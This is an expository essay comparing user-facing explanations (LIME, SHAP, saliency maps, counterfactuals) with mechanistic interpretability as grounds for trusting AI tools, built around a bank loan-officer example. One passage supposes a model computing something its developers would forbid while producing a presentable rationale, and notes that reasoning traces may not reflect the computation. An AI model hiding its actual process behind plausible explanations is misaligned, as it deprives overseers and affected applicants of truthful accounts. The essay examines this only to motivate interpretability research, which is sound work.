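# User-facing explanations and mechanistic transparency as grounds for trusting AI tools

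## Trust, reliance and two kinds of evidence about an AI tool

Explainable AI is the branch of computer science concerned with making the outputs of AI systems understandable to the people who receive them. These people must decide whether to act on a recommendation from a system whose workings they cannot follow. The common solution is to attach an explanation to the recommendation, such as a sentence, a chart or highlighted words. Many researchers who work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, consider these explanations the wrong evidence and want to examine the computation that produced the recommendation instead. Both groups think their evidence can justify trust in an AI tool, but they start from quite different premises.

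A bank's loan officers might use a tool that reads each application and recommends approval or refusal, leaving the final decision to the officer. If the tool recommends refusing an applicant who seems creditworthy to the officer, the bank could show her a line of text, such as "existing debts are high relative to income", or a bar chart with one bar for each item on the form. Or it could give her a report by a specialist who has examined the model, describing how it combines debt with income and stating that nothing in the computation serves as a proxy for the applicant's ethnicity. She could read the line of text about this applicant in seconds, but few loan officers could check the report's claims about the model.

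### What there is to look at inside a model

Most current AI tools run on neural networks, which are long calculations made of small, similar steps. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by fixed factors and adds up the results. In a common design, it passes on the sum if it is above zero, and zero otherwise. For example, a neuron might receive an applicant's income of 4 and debt of 3, both in tens of thousands, and multiply them by 0.5 and −1. The sum is 2 − 3 = −1, so it passes on zero. For an applicant with the same income and a debt of 1, it passes on 1. Thousands or billions of such steps, arranged in layers, produce a score for the application.

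The factors are the network's weights. To set them, developers train the network on past applications whose outcomes they know, and an automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The numbers that neurons compute for a particular applicant are the activations, which change from one applicant to the next while the weights stay the same. Nobody picks the weights by hand, and the neurons don't come with labels such as "debt" or "postcode".

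Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to supply such labels. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines it as the study of a network's inner computations in order to translate them into algorithms that a person can understand, and compares it, as is common in the field, to reverse-engineering a compiled computer program. Mechanistic evidence is evidence about a model's internal computation that researchers obtain by reading or altering its activations or weights.

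A language model is a neural network trained on text to predict the next fragment of a passage. It writes whole answers by predicting one fragment after another, so a loan tool built on one can produce a recommendation and a paragraph of reasons in a single response. Many language models also write a long text, called a reasoning trace, as they work on a problem before answering. The model produces written rationales and reasoning traces the same way it produces any other text, and nothing in that process guarantees that the words describe the activations that led to the answer.

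A feature attribution is an explanation that scores how much each input contributed to one output, like the bar chart in the loan case. Attributions are usually post-hoc explanations, meaning that a separate step produces them after the output, for a model that people can't read directly. The alternative is an inherently interpretable model, which is simple or structured enough that a person can follow how it reaches each output. An example is a short table of points for income and job tenure, with approval for anyone whose total is above a threshold.

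### Trust and reliance

Reliance is acting on a tool's output, so an observer can record it by noting whether an officer follows or overrides a recommendation. Trust is an attitude. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023) stress in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance. An officer who is short of time may accept recommendations from a tool she distrusts, and one who is confident in her own judgment may overrule a tool she trusts.

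Researchers have often measured trust by asking people how much they trust a tool, but the answers are a poor guide to whether people rely on it at the right moments. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) review 22 experiments on decisions made with AI advice and point out that a person can report high trust in a system merely because it tends to agree with her. Questionnaires cannot distinguish this from trust the system has earned.

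Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, call trust in a model warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it. For a tool that gives advice, this means that people trust the tool because it is reliable at the task, and would trust it less if it were not. Their test is to measure people's trust, make the model worse or better without changing anything else, and measure trust again. The amount by which trust changes indicates how much of it was warranted.

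Under this test, trust can be unwarranted even when the tool is trustworthy. A rich bank may have paid for both an attractive screen and an accurate model. If the screen won the officer's trust, that trust is unwarranted, because she would also have trusted a much worse model behind the same screen. Jacovi and colleagues add two conditions that matter for lending. The first is that trust needs something at stake, which for the officer is a default and for the applicant an undeserved refusal or a higher interest rate. The second is that trust is always in a particular commitment, which they call a contract. An officer can reasonably trust a tool to predict defaults without trusting it to treat ethnic groups alike, and evidence for one commitment may be useless for the other.

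Overreliance means accepting wrong outputs. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, defines it more broadly to include handing over decisions the system should not make at all. It also notes that too much trust is only one possible cause, since people also accept wrong outputs by mistake or to escape responsibility for the result.

### Accepting more answers and accepting the right ones

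Discernment is how much more often a user accepts correct outputs than incorrect ones. It is easy to confuse with how often the user accepts outputs overall, but the two can differ a lot.

Suppose the tool is right in 80 of 100 applications, and the officer accepts 70% of its answers but cannot tell right ones from wrong ones. She accepts 56 of the 80 right answers and 14 of the 20 wrong ones, and overrides the rest. Because the task has only two possible answers, she is correct whenever she overrides a wrong one. She does this 6 times, which brings her total to 62 correct decisions.

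Now the bank adds an explanation whose only effect is to make every answer more convincing, and she accepts 90% of the answers. She accepts 72 right answers and 18 wrong ones, and overrides 2 wrong ones, so her correct decisions rise to 74. If the bank counted only correct decisions, the explanation would look like a clear success. Yet the officer is no better at spotting errors, and she now accepts 18 bad recommendations, up from 14.

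| Tool right in | The officer accepts | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Wrong answers overridden | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 of 100 | 70%, no discernment | 56 | 14 | 6 | 62 |
| 80 of 100 | 90%, no discernment | 72 | 18 | 2 | 74 |
| 80 of 100 | 70%, with discernment | 64 | 6 | 14 | 78 |
| 50 of 100 | 70%, no discernment | 35 | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| 50 of 100 | 90%, no discernment | 45 | 45 | 5 | 50 |

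The third row describes an officer who accepts as many answers as she did at the start, but now accepts 80% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Her discernment is 50 percentage points, and she makes 78 correct decisions, more than persuasion achieved. The last two rows repeat the persuasion with a tool that is right half the time, and the number of correct decisions doesn't change. If the tool were right less than half the time, persuasion would reduce that number.

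All five rows come from one formula. Write *p* for the share of the tool's answers that are right, *a* for the share the user accepts, and *d* for her discernment, the acceptance rate for right answers minus the rate for wrong ones. Then:

share of correct decisions = (1 − *p*) + (2*p* − 1)·*a* + 2*p*(1 − *p*)·*d*

For the tool that is right in 80 of 100 cases, this becomes 0.2 + 0.6*a* + 0.32*d*. Raising acceptance, *a*, from 0.7 to 0.9 adds 0.12, which is the jump from 62 to 74. For the tool that is right half the time, the *a* term is zero, so only discernment, *d*, can raise the result.

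The formula also implies that an officer with no discernment does best by accepting every recommendation, which gives 80 correct decisions, the same as the tool working alone. Every override she makes at random lowers accuracy on average. Her oversight can therefore improve on the tool only if she has discernment, and she must also accept enough of its recommendations. Schoeffer and colleagues prove that below a certain acceptance rate, 60% for this tool, the pair must do worse than the tool alone, however well the human chooses. In their example, a user follows 7 of 10 recommendations from a tool with 70% accuracy. Depending on which 7 she follows, between 40% and 100% of her decisions are correct.

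*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) uses the same separation in a method for analysing experiments. It defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the recommendation, and compares people with a rational decision-maker facing the same task. The comparison splits people's losses into a part from relying too much or too little and a part from failing to tell the cases apart. The persuaded loan officer reduced the first part, because someone who cannot tell the cases apart should accept more recommendations from a tool this good, but she did not reduce the second.

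Acceptance figures are also a weak measure of reliance, because an officer who follows a correct recommendation may have been about to make the same decision anyway. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 experiments therefore had participants decide first, then see the AI's advice, then decide again. Researchers can then count separately how often advice corrected a participant's error and how often a participant kept a correct judgement despite bad advice. This design loses some realism, since Schoeffer and colleagues observe that many real decisions include no independent first judgement and that people may anchor on their initial guess.

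### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation can be convincing but false. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausible explanations, which people find convincing, from faithful ones, which report what actually produced the output. It gives the example of a system in which an extra component, trained on explanations that people wrote, generates text to accompany the model's decision. The text may be plausible, but nothing ensures that it is faithful. If such a component were trained on a bank's old refusal letters, it would write convincing refusal letters regardless of how the model reached its decision.

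They think an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case. Their example is a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with reasons that the judge mistakes for the model's own. The loan officer is in the same position, with less at stake. If the applicant challenges the refusal, the officer will defend it with reasons that may have played no part in the model's output.

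An explanation can improve users' decisions without being faithful to what the model used, so better decisions are not evidence of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg show this with an imaginary system that highlights words in a text. When the model's answer is right, the system highlights random meaningful words; when the answer is wrong, it highlights random punctuation marks. Users soon learn to accept answers with sensible-looking highlights and reject the others. Their decisions improve even though the highlights have no connection with what the model used. The improvement shows only that the look of the explanations correlates with the correctness of the answers.

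People's ratings can't establish whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone able to judge whether it matched the model's process would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Faithfulness therefore has to be tested on the model itself, for instance by deleting the inputs that an explanation marks as important and seeing whether the output changes. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation will pass such tests on every input, because an explanation simplifies and so loses information. They propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree and asking whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given use. That seems the right standard for the loan case, where "mainly your debts" can be a true account of a refusal even if forty other quantities also entered the sum.

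### Explanations as one part of good design

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, founder of the Human-Computer Interaction Laboratory at the University of Maryland, has made the best-known case for building AI around its users. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2022) argues that more automation need not mean less human control, and that good design can provide a great deal of both. He calls the resulting products "supertools", which amplify what people can do and leave them in charge. His keynote the same year, *Human-Centered AI*, gives examples ranging from spelling correction and digital camera controls to the Bloomberg terminal that financial traders use. An earlier essay, also called *Human Centered AI* (Shneiderman, 2021), lists mortgages among the decisions where designs that put machine autonomy first make hidden bias more dangerous.

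Five of the keynote's fifteen recommendations for governing AI concern the software team, and a Research Features profile of Shneiderman's work describes what each contributes. Audit trails record who did what and when, like an aircraft's flight recorder, so that investigators can analyse failures. Software engineering workflows govern how the team collects, cleans and labels data. Verification and validation testing raises the chance that the system does what users expect, and bias testing checks whether the training data are current and fair. Explainable user interfaces let someone who has been refused a mortgage or a job understand the decision, change what they can, or contest it.

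Explanation is one safeguard among several, and Shneiderman is not strongly committed to explanations given after the fact. The keynote compares a post-hoc report on a mortgage refusal with what Shneiderman calls a prospective interface, an interactive visual display that applicants can explore before deciding anything, so that the outcome does not surprise them. Experiments in which post-hoc explanations fail to help users would be evidence against adopting the fifth practice, explanation, without the other four, but they would not undermine most of Shneiderman's programme.

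Researchers disagree about whether "tool" is still the right word for a system that converses. In a mailing-list letter of March 2026, *155th NOTE on Human-Centered AI*, Shneiderman maintains that AI is "just a tool (or a supertool)", because only people have goals and intentions. He also quotes a reply from the information scientist Chirag Shah, who agrees about what such systems are but thinks the phrase understates the stakes. Shah points out that a hammer does not alter what its users believe they know. Shneiderman proposes more visible controls, such as a panel of options beside a chatbot's text box. Such a panel changes what users can ask for but gives them no new information about whether an answer is right.

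### The case for looking inside

People who want internal evidence worry that a model's output can hide how it works. Better interfaces do not address this, because everything a user sees, including the explanation, is output. Two models can give the same answers on every application a bank has tried but compute them differently, one from debt and income, the other from a postcode pattern that happened to match in the test data. Their answers will diverge when the applicants change. A model might also compute something its developers would forbid if they knew of it, and still produce a presentable rationale. Alignment researchers have far graver cases than lending in mind, but they too want to examine the process because the danger may lie there. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka describe the main goal of mechanistic interpretability as safer AI and better-founded trust in it, to be reached by working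 upward from small components to an account of the whole.

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, distinguish explanation, the attempt to make a model's decisions understandable to end users so that they will trust it, from interpretation, the attempt to find out how the model works. They judge explanation in this sense a failure. One of their arguments is meant to cover any post-hoc method that explains a model through a second, simpler model. If the simpler model were completely faithful, they argue, the original would no longer be opaque and would need no explaining, so the simpler model must be unfaithful or its faithfulness must be unknown. This argument rules out a perfect copy, but not a partial account that is accurate as far as it goes, which is all that a graded notion of faithfulness requires.

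Afroogh and colleagues want qualified experts to check a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes. They leave the study of internals, such as activations, to technical specialists rather than users. Their proposal points to a third kind of evidence, the tool's record, which competes with both explanations and internals. If the bank knows that the tool was right in 80 of the last 100 comparable cases, an officer has a reason to rely on it without knowing how it works, and explanations and internal evidence have to add something to that record.

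### The two arguments as premises

The argument for explanations, in its simplest complete form, has two premises and a conclusion:

- (E1) The explanation reports what drove the output.
- (E2) Reading it improves the user's discernment.
- (E3) So the user's trust follows the tool's reliability.

The step from E2 to E3 is sound in principle, and the loan figures show why. An officer who accepts 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones will accept 70 answers in 100 from the good tool. If it is replaced with the tool that is right half the time and those two rates hold, she will accept 55. Her reliance falls because the tool got worse, which is the test for warranted trust. The officer without discernment accepts 70 from either tool.

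A credit-scoring model described by Jacovi and colleagues shows how E2 itself can be true. The model does no better than chance overall but is more often right for some groups of applicants than for others. Suppose it is right for 45 of 50 salaried applicants and 5 of 50 self-employed ones. An officer who learns this can follow the model for the salaried applicants and do the opposite for the self-employed ones. She will then make 90 correct decisions out of 100, even though the model is unchanged and is still right in only 50 cases.

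But E1 is not enough for E2. According to Jacovi and colleagues, a view of the model's reasoning can earn trust only if the user understands the true process and already has some idea of what acceptable reasoning looks like. A user who learns that the number of commas in a letter swung the decision has a reason to reject it, but if a particular ratio swung it and she has no view about that ratio, even a faithful explanation doesn't help her judge the decision. E2 does not depend on E1 either. The highlighted punctuation marks show that a bogus explanation can improve discernment as long as its appearance happens to correlate with the model's accuracy. A bank might settle for that if it only wanted to catch wrong answers, but applicants need the actual reasons to contest refusals, and regulators need them to look for discrimination.

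Loi and a co-author at ETH Zurich (2022), writing about medical AI, treat trusting a system as, roughly, relying on it without monitoring it. If the officer must study an explanation for every application, she is monitoring the tool. On their account, the explanation fosters trust only by giving her a justification for thinking the tool trustworthy.

The argument for internal evidence runs as follows:

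- (M1) The methods for reading a model's internals report what the model computes.
- (M2) They cover enough of the computation that a harmful process would show.
- (M3) The finding holds when the tool is in use, and those who rely on the tool may lean on it.

If all three hold, trust in the tool is warranted. M1 is the counterpart of E1, and reading numbers from inside a model does not guarantee that M1 holds. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of attention, a component in many language models that assigns weights to the input words. Researchers treated those weights as a built-in explanation of the output until several studies cast doubt on their faithfulness.

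M2 has no counterpart in the argument for explanations, and it is hard to satisfy. A specialist can show that a loan model uses postcode as a proxy for ethnicity with one good demonstration, but to show that it doesn't, she has to check every part of the model where such a proxy might be. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka acknowledge that most current work addresses only parts of the larger aim of reverse-engineering a network. Internal evidence can therefore give strong grounds for distrusting a model well before it gives adequate grounds for trusting it.

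Explanations and specialists' reports would also help the officer in different ways. An explanation comes with each application and is supposed to help her pick out the 20 bad answers in 100. She may learn from a specialist's report on the model as a whole that she can safely accept every answer, which would raise her correct decisions from 62 to 80. The report can help her exceed 80 only if it also identifies the kinds of case the model gets wrong, or if the bank runs some internal check on every application. But it can also provide evidence about harms that a count of correct decisions leaves out, such as when a model is right equally often for two groups but refuses applicants from one of them for a forbidden reason.

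M3 is about people as much as models, because the officer will not read activations herself but will hear from someone who has. Jacovi and colleagues class this as trust by proxy, in which an expert's opinion of a system's reasoning or behaviour gives non-experts a ground for trusting it. Whether the officer should believe the expert is a question of trust between people that no property of the model can settle, and the expert may have nothing to lose if the tool fails. The test for warranted trust also applies to this chain. The officer's trust is warranted only if someone would examine the model again after the bank retrained it, notice if it had got worse, and tell her.

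## Feature attributions and explanation interfaces

Premise E1 in the argument for explanations is that an explanation reports what drove the output. Whether that is true depends on how a program produces the explanation. LIME, SHAP and saliency maps, three widely used post-hoc methods, are feature attributions, which score each input. Counterfactual explanations instead describe a change to the inputs that would have changed the result. Afroogh and colleagues write that such methods became mainstream after DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, began a programme on explainable AI in 2016.

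### LIME

A model that is too complicated to describe as a whole can still behave simply around a single case, much as a short stretch of a curve is almost straight. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which relies on this local simplicity. LIME only needs to run the model and doesn't require access to its internals.

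Suppose the loan tool also reads a letter from the applicant. LIME makes thousands of copies of the letter, deletes random words from each, and runs the model on every copy. It then fits a linear model, which adds up one number per word, to reproduce the scores. Copies closer to the original letter count for more in the fit, and only a handful of words can have nonzero numbers. Those numbers are the explanation, and a positive number for "permanent" means that copies containing the word tended to score higher. For images, LIME greys out patches of similar pixels instead of deleting words.

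LIME picks the simple model *g* that minimises *L*(*f*, *g*, π) + Ω(*g*), where *f* is the original model, π weights each altered copy by its closeness to the case, *L* is the weighted squared error of *g* against *f*, and Ω is a penalty for complexity.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on classifiers of book and DVD reviews, which they trained so that no prediction used more than ten words. They therefore knew which words the classifiers used, and LIME recovered over 90% of them. This supports E1, though only for models simple enough to need little explanation. They also acknowledge two limits. If a model is highly nonlinear even close to the case being explained, no linear model will fit it. And if a model labels every sepia photograph "retro", the presence or absence of image patches can't express the reason.

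### SHAP and the Shapley value

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrowed a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payout among players. In their method, SHAP, the players are the inputs, and the payout is the difference between the model's score for this applicant and its average score. Write *v*(*S*) for the score the model would be expected to give if only the inputs in the set *S* were known, and *F* for the set of all inputs. The Shapley value of input *i* is:

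φ(*i*) = Σ [ |*S*|! (|*F*| − |*S*| − 1)! / |*F*|! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum runs over every set *S* that leaves out *i*. The right-hand bracket is the change in the score when input *i* joins the set. The left-hand bracket weights each change so that the sum is the average change over every order in which the inputs could become known.

Take a loan model with two inputs. It scores an applicant 0.30 with neither input known, 0.50 with only her income, 0.40 with only her postcode, and 0.80 with both. There are two possible orders:

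| Order | Income adds | Postcode adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then postcode | 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20 | 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 |
| Postcode, then income | 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40 | 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The two values add up to 0.50, the full difference between 0.30 and 0.80. But if income and postcode had acted separately, they would have added only 0.20 + 0.10, for a score of 0.60. The remaining 0.20 is an interaction, which occurs only when this income is combined with this postcode. The Shapley value assigns half of it to each input, so a bar chart with bars of 0.30 and 0.20 doesn't show that there was an interaction.

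The loss can matter. Another model might score the same applicant 0.30, 0.60, 0.50 and 0.80 in the same four situations. It has no interaction, yet income again gets 0.30 and postcode 0.20. If the bank approves anyone above 0.55, this model would approve the applicant on her income alone (0.60), but the model with the interaction would not (0.50). A regulator who asks whether she would have been approved on income alone can't tell from the bar charts, because they are identical for both models.

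Lundberg and Lee prove that the Shapley value is the only additive attribution with three properties: the attributions add up to the output, a missing input gets zero, and an input's attribution can't fall when the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much in every combination. This settles how to divide a score among inputs if one wants those properties, but it doesn't establish that the divided score answers the user's question.

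Computing the values exactly is slow, because 20 inputs have more than a million subsets. Practical versions of SHAP use samples, and often assume that the inputs are independent, though income and postcode clearly aren't. Under that assumption, the software estimates the score for a known income by pairing it with postcodes from all applicants. Some of these pairs hardly ever occur, so the attribution partly reflects how the model scores unrealistic applicants.

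### Saliency maps

A saliency map colours the pixels of an image by their importance to the model's output. The basic version uses the gradient, which measures how fast the output score changes when one pixel changes slightly and the others stay fixed.

The neuron from the earlier loan example, which multiplies income by 0.5 and debt by −1, illustrates this. For an applicant with an income of 4 and a debt of 1, the gradient is 0.5 for income and −1 for debt. If the debt is 3 instead, the sum is −1, so the neuron outputs zero, and small changes to income or debt would not change that. Both gradients are therefore zero, even though the debt caused the zero output.

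Integrated Gradients is meant to fix this. It starts from a baseline input that stands for "nothing there", moves gradually to the real input, and adds up the gradients along the way. The result depends on the baseline. For the applicant with a debt of 3, a baseline of no income and no debt again gives zero for both inputs, but a baseline with the same income and no debt gives −2 for debt, which matches the fall in the neuron's output from 2 to 0.

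Other variants are designed to produce cleaner maps. SmoothGrad averages the maps from many noisy copies of the image. Grad-CAM works from a late layer of the network, and guided backpropagation discards negative values as it carries the gradient back towards the pixels.

### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed telling people what would have had to be different for a decision to change. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to an applicant with an income of £30,000 and tells her it would have offered the loan at £45,000. Such an explanation lists the inputs that led to one score and a set of altered values that would have led to another, with everything else held constant. Ideally, it describes the "closest possible world", the smallest change that produces the desired result.

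"Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box" responded to a debate over whether EU data protection law gives people a right to an explanation. It proposed explanations that help a person understand a decision, contest it, or get a different one next time, without the company having to describe the model's internal logic.

A counterfactual satisfies E1 in a narrow but solid sense, because anyone with access to the model can enter £45,000 and see whether the answer changes. It describes how the output depends on the inputs, but not the process in between. Its weakness is that many different changes might reverse a refusal, and the software's designer decides which ones the applicant sees. Wachter and colleagues point out that the smallest change isn't always the most useful, since some inputs can't be changed and others only change together. For example, an applicant who raises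 her income by moving to a new job also resets her job tenure, which the counterfactual held constant.

### The interfaces that carry explanations

Chromik and Butz define an explanation user interface as all the outputs of an explainable system that a user can directly interact with. They note that most research is about computing explanations and comparatively little is about presenting them. The usual forms are bar charts for SHAP, highlighted words for LIME, heat maps for images and sentences for counterfactuals. In an illustration by Ribeiro and colleagues, a doctor receives a prediction of flu and a short list of symptoms, with "sneeze" and "headache" coloured as evidence for flu and "no fatigue" as evidence against it.

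In *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, Liao and Varshney (2021) recommend choosing an explanation technique based on what the user needs to know. A loan officer who wonders why the model rejected an applicant might want an attribution, while the applicant will probably prefer a counterfactual. Few systems let people ask follow-up questions. Afroogh and colleagues cite Hoffman's review of 34 explanation systems from 2019 to 2021, most of which were non-interactive or did little to help users make sense of the model.

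Shneiderman prefers prospective interfaces to explanations after the fact. With a prospective interface for mortgages, an applicant moves sliders for her income, deposit and loan amount and watches the likely decision change. The interface guides her through the steps, as a well-made online checkout does, so that she doesn't become confused and need an explanation.

If the sliders run the bank's actual model, they have the advantage of showing its real outputs, with no simpler model or averaging rule in between. An applicant can find her own counterfactuals, including ones the bank would not have selected. She can also learn how to game the model, which is a drawback for the bank. Wachter and colleagues list gaming and the loss of trade secrets among companies' reasons for not disclosing how their systems work.

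### Do the maps depend on the model?

A minimal test of E1 is to replace the model with a useless one and see whether the explanation changes. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, did this in two ways. They replaced the weights of trained image networks with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the saliency maps at each stage with the originals. They also trained new networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised over 95% of the shuffled labels but did no better than chance on new images, so an explanation that tracks what a network has learned should look quite different for them.

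The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation failed, both alone and combined with Grad-CAM, because the maps stayed almost the same even after Adebayo and colleagues had randomised the entire network. These maps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines in a picture without using any model.

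Integrated Gradients fell in between. With much of the network randomised, its map of a bird still looked like a bird, but the pattern of positive and negative scores no longer matched the original. A viewer could easily have taken the map for a sensible explanation. This clearly illustrates Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction between plausible and faithful explanations, since the bird's outline comes from the photograph and people recognise it whatever the network has learned.

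*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) challenged the verdict on guided backpropagation, finding that the results of the randomisation test depend on the task. Guided backpropagation also passed the test on artificial images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. One likely reason is that a photograph with a single central object contains little else for a map to highlight, so a good map and a meaningless one can look alike.

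Researchers still use the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to the maps of a new image model called HiT, finds little similarity between the maps before and after randomisation, and concludes that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. The test doesn't support so strong a conclusion. A map that changes with the weights does depend on the model, which rules out the crudest kind of unfaithfulness, but it could still highlight the wrong region. A failed test is more informative, at least on a well-chosen task.

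### Methods that disagree

When two methods explain the same output differently, a user needs to know which to believe. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work, and 21 said they often encountered such disagreements. One described a refused loan where a bankruptcy contributed to the refusal according to one explanation but weighed against it according to another.

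Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods, including LIME, a version of SHAP and four based on gradients, on four datasets. For a neural network that predicted reoffending from seven facts about a defendant, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders. The methods disagreed more on a dataset of 1,000 German loan applicants with twenty inputs each. On news articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of the top eleven words in the same position. On images, LIME and SHAP agreed closely on which patches mattered (rank correlation 0.90), but Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad showed essentially no agreement on single pixels (0.001).

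The methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, because they compute different things. For the neuron with a debt of 3, the gradient was zero and Integrated Gradients gave −2 from one baseline, and both are correct. But a loan officer sees a single bar chart under a heading such as "reasons for this decision" and can't tell which quantity it shows. Specialists also struggle with conflicting explanations. When Krishna and colleagues showed some to practitioners, 86% of the responses indicated either an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or no idea how to resolve the conflict.

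*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that the methods agree more, which could spare users some confusion. But two methods can agree and both be unfaithful, so agreement is at best weak evidence for E1. The paper itself treats explanations as one signal to use alongside other ways of checking a model.

### What attributions cannot reveal

The most general result against attributions is a mathematical one from *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) ask whether a user can infer from an attribution how the model behaves near a given case, such as whether it would score an applicant higher if her debt were smaller. Their main theorem covers attributions that are complete and linear, which includes SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Complete attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and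 its average output over some baseline cases. Attributions are linear if, when a model adds up a separate function of each input, each input's attribution depends only on its own function.

To see how the proof works, suppose a model uses only debt, the applicant has a debt of 3, and the baseline is two people with debts of 1 and 9. Because the model has a single input, completeness alone determines the attribution, which is the applicant's score minus the average score of the baseline cases.

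| Model | Score at debt 1 | Score at debt 3 | Score at debt 9 | Baseline average | Attribution to debt | If the applicant pays off some debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 | Her score rises |
| B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 | Her score falls |
| C | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | +0.1 | Her score rises |

Models A and B produce the same attribution, but the applicant needs opposite advice under each. Suppose model C is identical to A for all debts up to 5 and differs only beyond that. The applicant's prospects are the same under A and C, yet debt gets a score of zero in A and +0.1 in C. She might even take the positive score to mean that more debt would help her, when it would hurt. These problems arise because the attribution depends on how the model treats people very different from the applicant, which is irrelevant to what she should do.

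The theorem makes two assumptions. The first is that the inputs vary continuously around the case and some of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. The second is that the kind of model is flexible enough to behave in any given way near the case while following a different set of straight lines elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size are flexible enough, but linear models aren't, and attributions do identify a linear model's behaviour. Under these assumptions, any rule that uses the attribution to guess which of two behaviours a model has will have a guaranteed success rate for each behaviour, and the two rates add up to at most 1, which a coin flip also achieves.

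This is a worst-case guarantee, and attributions might be more reliable for the models that banks actually train than for the ones in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, including one on credit approval. They changed inputs one at a time to see how each network responded, and checked whether attributions would have predicted the response. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost every experiment. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images. The image experiments are rather harsh because they test single pixels, whereas people read saliency maps by region. The poor results on the credit-style data are more troubling because those data are closer to how people use SHAP in practice.

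Their alternative is to change the input many times and record the model's outputs. They prove that this works, but it takes roughly 20,000 runs to catch over 90% of the cases where a smoothly varying model reacts to a change in a group of ten inputs. A computer can manage that, but an applicant with sliders will try perhaps a dozen combinations. She may miss the combination that matters, even though each result she sees is true of the model.

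### The 2026 critique

Some of the objections that Afroogh and colleagues raised in 2026 concern how people interpret an attribution rather than how the software computes it. Their central example is the suppressor variable, an input that does not predict the outcome by itself but helps the model remove irrelevant variation from another input. Suppose long job tenure signals reliability, but older applicants also have longer tenure just because they are older. A model can use age to subtract the part of tenure that is due to age. Age then gets a large attribution even if older and younger applicants default equally often. The attribution is faithful, since the model does use age, but a loan officer who reads it as "older people are worse risks" is wrong, because it only describes how the model uses age.

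In another case from Afroogh and colleagues, a language model assigned brain-scan protocols, and Integrated Gradients highlighted words whose removal badly damaged the model's performance. Experts found that the highlights often missed the clinically decisive concepts and favoured generic terms, which Afroogh and colleagues count against the highlights. But if removing the highlighted words damaged performance, the highlights were at least partly right about which words the model relied on, and the experts may have found a defect in the model itself.

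They also describe a paradox. An explanation that captures a complex model's workings is too complicated for users, and one that users can follow leaves out so much that it misleads them. This is true of a bar chart presented as the reasons for an output, but it is less convincing as a general law. A counterfactual is short and exactly true of the model, as long as it is presented as only one fact about how the output depends on the inputs. Others, including the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, respond to such problems by calling for inherently interpretable models in high-stakes decisions.

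### Finding bugs and spurious cues

Even Afroogh and colleagues grant that these tools work well as debugging aids, and the best-known example comes from the paper that introduced LIME. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish posts in an online discussion group about atheism from posts in one about Christianity. It was right on 94% of the test posts, but LIME highlighted words from message headers, such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", that have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. On ordinary web pages about the two subjects, the classifier's accuracy was only 57.3%. A version trained without many of these cues scored 88.6% on the original test and 69.0% on the web pages, so anyone choosing by test accuracy would have picked the model that did worse on the web pages.

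To stage the same problem, the researchers trained a classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. After seeing LIME's highlights, 25 of 27 graduate students mentioned snow as a possible cue, up from 12. But the planted flaw was easy to recognise, and a cue such as a combination of income and postcode would be much harder to spot in a list of scores.

Attributions remain useful for debugging despite the theorems, because a developer does not have to believe them. She can treat an attribution as a lead, remove the suspicious words, retrain the model and test it on fresh data. If the lead was false, she has lost an afternoon. A loan officer who reads a bar chart before deciding on an application usually has no way to test it, so she needs E1 to be true of that application.

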